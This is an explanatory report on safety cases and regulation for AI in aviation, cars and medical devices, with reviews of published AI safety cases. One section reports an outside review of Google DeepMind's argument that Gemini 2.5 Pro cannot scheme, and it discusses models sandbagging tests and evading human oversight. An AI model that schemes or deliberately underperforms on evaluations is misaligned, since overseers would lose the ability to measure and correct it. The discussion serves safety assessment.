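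Reinforcement learning does not raise this problem if developers train the model in a simulator, then freeze it and test it like any other frozen model. EUROCAE plans to report by mid-2027 on what ED-324 would need for reinforcement learning.

Winther and Fredriksen's designs would let a model keep learning, but current aviation policy provides only limited scope for this. EASA does not let developers apply less rigour to a machine learning component just because it is part of a larger system. The aircraft's designers would have to show in the safety assessment that the AI's failures have limited effects, and still persuade EASA to accept learning in flight.

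Cars receive software updates much more often than aircraft do, so carmakers face a milder version of the problem even with fixed models. Under UL 4600, the developer is expected to keep the safety case up to date throughout the vehicle's life. If a company wants to release a new model every month but needs three months to assess each one, it must either delay releases or find parts of the old argument that it can safely reuse.

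## Medical regulation and the EU AI Act

A company's stated purpose for its software can decide whether the software needs a medical regulator's approval. A language model that answers general questions is not a medical device, but a product built on the same model is one if a company sells it to detect sepsis. US and English rules for medical software therefore start from the stated use. The EU's AI Act also starts from the stated use when it regulates products, but it places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models.

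### The FDA's seven steps

By January 2025, the FDA had experience with more than 500 drug submissions since 2016 that included AI. That month it published its draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft does not cover AI that helps discover drugs or only helps with internal paperwork. It recommends seven steps:

1. Write down the question that the model will help to answer.
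2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance in that context, backed by evidence.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

Model risk in the third step combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The company rates the two independently and doesn't consider how it uses the model when rating consequence, so extra evidence can lower only the influence rating.

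In the FDA's Drug B example, the decision consequence is high, but the manufacturer's own sample measurements keep the vial-checking model's influence low and its risk medium. If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the same model would decide alone about the same vials, so its influence and risk would be high. The FDA does not work through this variation, but the higher ratings follow from the definitions. At high risk, the manufacturer would have to meet stricter performance criteria and describe the model in more detail.

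The low rating for influence is questionable even with the samples. Suppose a fault leaves 1 vial in 100 short and the manufacturer measures 20 vials. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is short, so detecting that fault depends mostly on the model. If the fault affected every vial, the first measurement would show it. A reviewer should therefore ask which of the model's errors the other evidence would reveal.

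The plan in the fourth step should match the model risk. The FDA may ask for very little for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for the model's design, the data used to develop it, the training method and test results with confidence intervals. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together.

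Companies should also say whether they started from a pre-trained model and, if so, which data its developer trained it on. A company that pays for access to a closed language model may be unable to identify that data.

If the evidence is insufficient at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls or change the modelling approach. It can also revise or abandon the context of use. For example, a company that cannot show a model is good enough to decide alone might still be able to use it as a second check.

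The draft is not binding, and companies may propose another approach that satisfies the law. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

### AI medical devices in the United States

With some exceptions, US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Labels, advertisements and statements by sales staff can be evidence of that intended use.

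Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which must have the same intended use. The evidence must also match that use. Another FDA draft from January 2025, summarised in JD Supra's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices*, asks makers to explain how their data represents the device's intended patients.

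A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it make certain changes without one. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change.
- The method for making and testing it, including the results it must achieve.
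- An assessment of its benefits and risks.

Suppose a device detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from two camera models, and the maker expects to add a third. Its plan would describe the new camera, the number of test photographs, how specialists will label them, and the minimum share of cases the device must detect. Under the plan, the maker could release the retrained version only if it reached that minimum. The maker could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because that would be a new intended use.

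Such a plan is harder to write for a device built on another company's language model, because the maker can say how it will test the supplier's next version but not what will be different about it. The plan should also limit how many versions the maker may try, since a slightly unsafe version will eventually pass by luck if it tests enough of them.

In 2025 the FDA approached generative AI mainly through its existing device rules. By November it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. That month its digital health advisory committee considered a hypothetical AI therapist built on a language model, first as a prescription treatment for adults a doctor had diagnosed with depression. It then discussed changes such as selling the product without a prescription. The model could be identical in both cases, but without a prescription there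 might be no doctor to notice that a user was suicidal.

Atlas Compliance's *What's New in the FDA's 2025 Draft Guidance on AI/ML* reports that the FDA also intends to identify devices that use foundation models, such as large language models. Such a label would help hospitals see which of their products might share a fault, but it would not show whether the products are safe.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. US law already exempted some of this software from device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA said it would also not enforce the rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Makers of products built on language models could benefit, but they will find the independent review condition hard to meet. A language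 model can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a clinician would also need the patient's data and the relevant guideline to check the recommendation.

### England's clinical safety cases

In England, companies that make IT for health services must write a safety case even if their software is not a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the software. Both organisations must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. Each also needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, to approve the work.

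On Ward 7, the hospital and the company that sells the letter-drafting software would each write a safety case. The company could show that its software blocks letters for children, but only the hospital could show that its doctors have time to read the drafts. If the hospital built the software itself, it would have to meet both standards.

The developer of the underlying language model has no duties under either standard unless it also makes the health product. The software company therefore has to analyse hazards from a model it may be unable to inspect.

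These standards are the closest that medical regulation comes to the safety cases of the nuclear and offshore industries, but the software can go live without an outside regulator accepting its clinical safety case. The officer who approves the case usually works for the organisation that wrote it, so a hospital should read the maker's report critically before relying on it.

### The EU AI Act's two tracks

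The AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models.

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the duties** | The system's intended purpose | The model's generality, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| **Who has the main duties** | The provider of the system | The provider of the model |
| **Main question** | Are the risks of this use acceptable? | Could the model cause large-scale harm across the EU? |
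| **Main articles** | 6, 9 and 25 | 51 to 55 |
| **Who checks** | For most AI medical devices, an independent "notified body" | The European Commission's AI Office |

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. This covers most AI medical devices, but generally not those in the lowest risk class, which their makers assess themselves. A system can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

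Article 9 requires the provider to identify the system's foreseeable risks in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks through design where feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against predefined metrics and probability thresholds that suit the intended purpose. A provider could use a safety case to explain why its tests support its judgement about the remaining risk, although the Act does not use that term.

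Providers of general-purpose models have to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model poses such a risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

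Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of a particular use. A model trained with 10^23 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold, could kill a patient by recommending the wrong insulin dose, while a model above the threshold might only draft menus for the hospital canteen. The threshold is meant to identify models that could cause harm on a large scale, so it cannot replace an assessment of each use.

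Developers can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers four main systemic risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed this chapter must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. The report resembles a safety case, but its main claim covers the model across all uses. The code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that the developer has complied with the Act.

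### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
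| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

A high-risk system already on sale when the new duties take effect for its category is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. One sale is enough, so a company that lawfully sells its first copy on 1 August 2028 could keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. A maker that replaced the language model inside its product would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

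Medical devices may leave this track before the 2028 date. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the device laws and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament sought a similar change through the 2026 amendments, according to Medical Device Network's coverage of a vote that March. The industry body MedTech Europe says the national governments' position prevailed, so device makers still face duties under both device law and the AI Act.

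On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal to revise medical device law and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments would still have to agree.

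TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning has some basis in the law. If medical devices moved to the part of the list that now includes machinery, Articles 9 and 25 would no longer apply to them directly. Device law already requires makers to manage risks, but the duties of the companies that supply their AI models would be more likely to disappear.

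### One language model on both tracks

Suppose a supplier trains a language model with 10^26 calculations. A separate company, the maker, builds a product on it that reads hospital notes and recommends doses of a blood thinner. The maker sells it to a hospital in Ireland after August 2028. Suppose also that the Act's high-risk rules still apply to medical devices at that time.

The supplier's model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the supplier must address dangers such as help with weapons. The maker's product is a medical device that needs an independent assessment because a wrong dose could kill a patient, so it is also a high-risk AI system.

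| Who | What they must show or do | What they do not have to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | Assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and give the maker information about the model | That the model recommends the right doses |
| **Maker** | Show that the product is accurate enough, that its remaining risks are acceptable and that its clinical benefits justify them | That the model cannot help someone make a weapon |
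| **Notified body** | Check the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale | That the model is safe in other products |
| **Hospital** | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the product, monitor it and keep its records | That the maker's tests were sound |

The 2026 amendments give notified bodies a separate code for systems based on generative AI. A body qualified to assess software that classifies scans may therefore need a wider designation before it can assess the dosing product.

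Article 25 requires the supplier and the maker to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The maker could use this to ask for the exact model version, known failures and notice of updates. The amendments added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking this duty, with the higher limit applying to large companies. Developers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

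The maker might also train the model further on medical notes. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if this further training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the maker used 10^21 calculations, that would be 0.001% of the original computing. The maker would still have to show that its product was safe, but would have no duty to check whether the extra training had weakened the model's refusals to help with weapons.

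If the supplier made the dosing product itself, it would have both sets of duties and still have two supervisors. The AI Office normally supervises both the model and the system when one company provides them, but the amendments leave AI in medical devices to national authorities.

The hospital could take on the maker's duties by accident. If it bought a general-purpose chatbot and adapted it to recommend doses, it would become the system's provider under Article 25, because it had given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The European Union now requires the original provider to help in such cases, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then still have to prove that the system was safe, but would have no right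 to that help.

### What falls between the tracks

The supplier of the dosing product's model may have tested it extensively without measuring anything the maker needs. The supplier sends its evaluations of systemic risk to the AI Office, and the Act does not require it to share the results with the maker. The supplier must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to the maker, but the Act's minimum list of information does not include error rates for particular tasks. The written agreement could require those error rates, but without an agreed standard for what information is "necessary", a small maker may have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

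This gap is wider until August 2028, because Article 25 has the same start date as the other high-risk duties. A company that builds a medical device on a language model today must already show under device law that the device is safe. The model's supplier must give the company basic information about the model, but does not yet have to sign the agreement that Article 25 requires. If medical devices leave the high-risk track, suppliers may never have to sign one for them unless the new device law includes a similar duty.

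Some risky uses are covered by neither the rules for high-risk systems nor those for systemic risk. A patient might ask a general chatbot whether to take a double dose of blood thinner after missing one. If the chatbot's provider has consistently excluded medical uses, the chatbot is unlikely to be a high-risk system. A single wrong answer is not a systemic risk, although widespread harm to public health could be. Other laws, such as consumer protection and product liability law, may still apply, but nobody has to show in advance that the chatbot gives safe answers about doses.

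A developer that publishes its model's weights may not know which companies use them. This makes it hard for the developer to sign an agreement with each device maker, though the Act does not exempt it from doing so. A device maker can also keep an old version of the model indefinitely, which avoids surprise updates but may mean the maker never hears about a fault the developer discovers later.

The same fault in a model could also harm patients through several products. Suppose a model drops the last item from long medication lists, and three companies use it in different devices. Each company reports injuries from its own device to the device authorities. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the AI Office might receive none of these reports. The supplier of a systemic-risk model has to track serious incidents, but it depends on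 the companies to report them. Each company could investigate its own device properly without learning that the other two devices have the same fault.

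## What published safety cases and their reviews have shown

A regulator that asks for a safety case has to judge whether the argument is any good. Outsiders get little practice at this because few complete safety cases for AI systems are public, partly because companies fear liability. When Swedish researchers prepared to publish a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, their industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to it, and the researchers largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what.

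That case and two others, from 2022 and 2023, applied the York method, AMLAS, to narrow models. All three contain enough detail for a reader to check the reasoning and find problems the authors did not discuss.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake

Borg and colleagues' *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case, with 34 items of evidence, for a neural network that recognizes pedestrians. The network is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars on rural roads that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If it classifies the object as a pedestrian, the car brakes.

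SMIRK's pedestrian-detection network alone raised about 2 false alarms per 1,000 images within 80 metres, above the limit of 1. The design therefore includes a second check, which rejects objects that look unlike the training data. This check cut false alarms from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so misses rose from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK still passed because it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, below the limit of 7%.

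The result looks worse when broken down by type of pedestrian. The check caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of men, 203 of children and 13 of women. If men made up about a third of the nearby pedestrians, as they did in the data as a whole, SMIRK missed between 8% and 9% of the nearby men, which is over the limit. The published case describes children as the most troublesome group and concludes that SMIRK meets every requirement.

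The large rise in misses appeared in the separate verification data, perhaps because some of the simulated men in that set wore clothes that the training images lacked. The check added only 21 misses in the developers' own test data, so testing on that data did not reveal the problem.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The network recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit two people who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. Even a perfect network could not have prevented these collisions, so the safety case for the whole car would have to deal with them, for example by limiting the car's speed.

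Simulation also made false alarms easier to avoid. The simulator contains only what developers add to it, and the objects that SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well SMIRK would avoid false alarms on roads with dogs, bins and scarecrows.

### A satellite wildfire alarm

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety case for a neural network on eight small satellites that would watch Oregon for fires. The satellites would send short text alerts, which reach the ground much faster than full images. With NASA's existing alert service, a fire could burn for about 51 hours in the worst case before anyone was notified.

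The case covers the hazards of the fire service missing a real fire and of it going to one that does not exist. The network has to find 95% of fires and raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. That limit comes from NASA's service, which raises about 52 false alerts among 5,000 monthly detections across the whole United States. Oregon covers less than 3% of the country, so a limit based on NASA's false alerts in Oregon would probably be much lower.

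The team also had trouble deciding which alerts were false. They had planned to compare the network's detections with NASA's, but the satellites had taken their images at different times, so people judged the images by eye. Some fires were ambiguous. Of the 921 detections, none were false alerts by the most generous count, 27 (about 3%) were by a moderate count, and 96 (about 10%) were by the strictest. About 1% of alerts from NASA's service are false.

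These counts come from simulated satellite passes, but the limit covers a month. If one pass produced 27 false alerts, two such passes would exceed the limit. The evidence on missed fires is better, since even the strictest count was only seven.

People from another organisation collected difficult images to verify the network. In every urban image, it reported fires that were not there. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should rule out urban areas. This is useful, but the satellites will still photograph towns, so someone has to make sure that the system discards those alerts and that the fire service has another way to learn of fires there. When the paper appeared, the network had not yet flown on a satellite.

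### An adviser for treating sepsis

Patients with sepsis often need fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors find it hard to choose the doses. A model called the AI Clinician learned from hospital records to recommend doses. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous choices with help from clinicians. One was to give little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and another was to give the highest drug dose to a patient whose pressure was already high.

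The researchers looked for these dangerous choices at 984,269 points in past patients' records. Clinicians had made one at 2.2% of the points, the original model recommended one at 2.0%, and a version retrained with penalties for such choices recommended one at 1.9%.

This is weak evidence that the model is safer than a doctor. The researchers scored the retrained model on the data it had learned from, using the same four choices they had trained it to avoid. The definitions of unsafe choices are also doubtful. When blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave little or no treatment more than half the time, so either intensive care is often dangerous or the definition includes reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were otherwise fairly well and others were near the end of life.

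The comparison with clinicians also does not show how many dangerous recommendations are acceptable, and the retrained model still made 18,929. Festor and colleagues did not carry out the AMLAS stages on data and deployment, and they say the tool needs more testing before doctors use it widely.

### What the AMLAS authors concluded

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues looked back at these three projects. In the sepsis project, the hardest part was deciding what the safety argument should cover and what the model had to achieve. This required clinicians, model developers and safety engineers to work together. Paterson and colleagues warned that AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, so engineers must combine it with a method for the whole system, as SMIRK's two collisions illustrate.

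Use can also reveal new kinds of error. When the prostate cancer tool's developers had to revisit their hazard analysis, one new hazard was that the tool could give the correct diagnosis, and so be scored as accurate, while marking too little of the tissue as cancerous.

Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid during use. The wildfire and sepsis projects had trouble with the first two, and none of the three projects got far enough to try the third.

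### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. They then checked the logic, worked out for themselves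 how the model could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against important parts of the original.

Many of the problems were about what the case covered. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case had informed a real decision or was a research exercise.

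The reviewers then looked for severe harm that happened without skilled deception. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone released a bad change and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

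The CrowdStrike incident is a fair objection to the main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm at all, even if misaligned. It shows that one bad change can be enough to cause such harm, but not how likely a model is to get one accepted. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paper is mainly about scheming.

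The tests were the other main weakness. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on tasks like those tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. Several tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Sandbagging can make a failed test weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time, and a model that hides the ability fails 90% of the time. If a reviewer initially considers the two equally likely, a failed test raises the probability that the ability is absent only from 50% to 51%. The reviewers tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence this way, but found the necessary probabilities too subjective to publish. They still found it useful to ask how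 likely each result would be if the claim were false.

DeepMind's argument also relied on people overseeing the model at least as well as they oversee human employees. DeepMind did not specify in the case who would check the model's work or who could stop it. A model can produce more work than people have time to review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.

The argument may also go out of date quickly. Planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, so DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. The paper extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, but did not specify any measurable sign that the conclusion had stopped being valid before then.

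Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also held the paper to a demanding standard by judging it as support for a deployment decision, a purpose it may never have served. They had little contact with the company, so some of the analysis they found missing may exist internally.

They recommend that developers give reviewers the following:

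- A definition of the system, its users and the decision that the case supports.
- The list of hazards, with a limit on the risk from each.
- The full design of each test, including any steps to prevent sandbagging.
- The developer's view of which parts of the argument are weakest.
- The conditions that would end the case's validity.

Where possible, reviewers should also be able to run tests themselves and ask questions over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues want the company, rather than individual employees, to be the named author, because the company is responsible for the decision and people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work.

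### Paper safety

A bad safety case can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for danger. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

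The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, later described the result as "paper safety". The documents were long and obscure, contractors wrote them without enough help from the people who operated the aircraft, and auditors checked only the process.

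Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest. The wildfire case contains a possible example. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that their strictest count of false alerts "marginally missed" the limit, although the count, 96, was nearly twice the limit of 52.

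Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that writing a safety case could distort the judgement of researchers at AI companies, because it would put them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he also doubted that known methods could produce enough evidence to rule out scheming if very capable AI arrived within a few years. The DeepMind review supports this doubt, since the reviewers found the evidence weak even for a model that is now old.

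### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

Haddon-Cave wanted to address paper safety by reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues did this with Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby in which authors and reviewers search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. They aim to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. If a doubt remains, the author has to assess the risk it creates and explain why that risk is acceptable.

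On Ward 7, for example, the hospital's argument relies on a trial in which doctors caught three-quarters of serious dose errors. A defeater might be that the trial took place on quiet mornings. The hospital could repeat the trial at the end of night shifts and record the doubt as answered if doctors still caught three-quarters, but if they caught fewer, it would have to set a stricter limit on errors in the drafts.

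The method works only if someone is willing to search hard for problems and has the power to delay approval when they find one. Listing defeaters or appointing an independent adviser does not ensure this. DeepMind listed several defeaters in its own case, but did not estimate the risks they left or explain why those risks were acceptable. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser and was still inadequate.

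### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted safety cases without empirical evidence that they were better than the alternatives. The Nimrod inquiry offers one piece of evidence in their favour, although the accident it investigated is equally an example of a safety case that failed. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is an informed judgement about a single accident, made when the investigators already knew what to look for.

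Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether safety cases reduce major accidents, because such accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has two a decade and safety cases cut this to one. Analysts would need more than 200 years of records before the change, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, along with new regulators, equipment and training, so even a clear fall in accidents would have several possible causes. Waymo has a safety case and a good crash record, but the record does not show how much the safety case contributed.

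The AI cases provide evidence about a more modest benefit, which is finding flaws. Verification revealed the wildfire network's failures in towns, and the outside review found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument. But ordinary testing might also have found the failures in towns, and nobody has shown that the review prevented any harm.

Researchers could measure this benefit directly by planting hazards in a design, giving it to many teams of engineers, and asking a random half of the teams to write a safety case. If those teams found more of the hazards in the same number of hours, that would be good evidence that writing a safety case helps engineers find hazards, but not that companies act on what their engineers find.

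### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can ask the questions below in order. If an answer matches the one in the third column, the reviewer should withhold approval until the author has fixed the problem.

| | Question | Stop if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What decision does the case support, and for what use? | Nobody can say | DeepMind's case may have been a research exercise |
| 2 | Which version and which parts of the system does it cover? | People will use something different from what the author tested | A supplier replaces Ward 7's model |
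| 3 | Which hazards would you list before you read the author's list? | The author has missed a serious, credible one | The Nimrod's fire risks |
| 4 | Where does each limit on risk come from? | It has no clear link to the people at risk | A national limit on false alerts, applied to Oregon |
| 5 | Could a system pass the tests and still exceed a limit? | Yes | A stop-sign detector with a good average score |
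| 6 | Do the test data resemble actual use, and did the developers keep them out of training? | The answer to either part is no | The sepsis adviser's score on its training data |
| 7 | Do the results hold for each important group and condition? | One of them exceeds the limit | SMIRK and nearby men |
| 8 | Who has measured how well the safeguards work? | The author only assumes that they work | Human oversight in DeepMind's case |
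| 9 | What is the best argument that the system is unsafe? | The author cannot answer it or justify the remaining risk | DeepMind's unresolved defeaters |
| 10 | What would end the approval, and who would notice? | Nobody is watching, or those watching cannot stop the system | Ward 7's pharmacy uses unsigned drafts |

The first four questions come early because a reviewer can answer them without studying any test results. Barrett and colleagues noticed many of their main concerns on first reading. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending months on the rest.

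Some problems are easy to fix. The wildfire team could narrow the purpose to exclude towns, provided that the system discards urban alerts. Other problems can't be solved without someone else's cooperation. If Ward 7's supplier will not promise to keep the tested version of the model available, the hospital should stop at question 2, however good the test results are.
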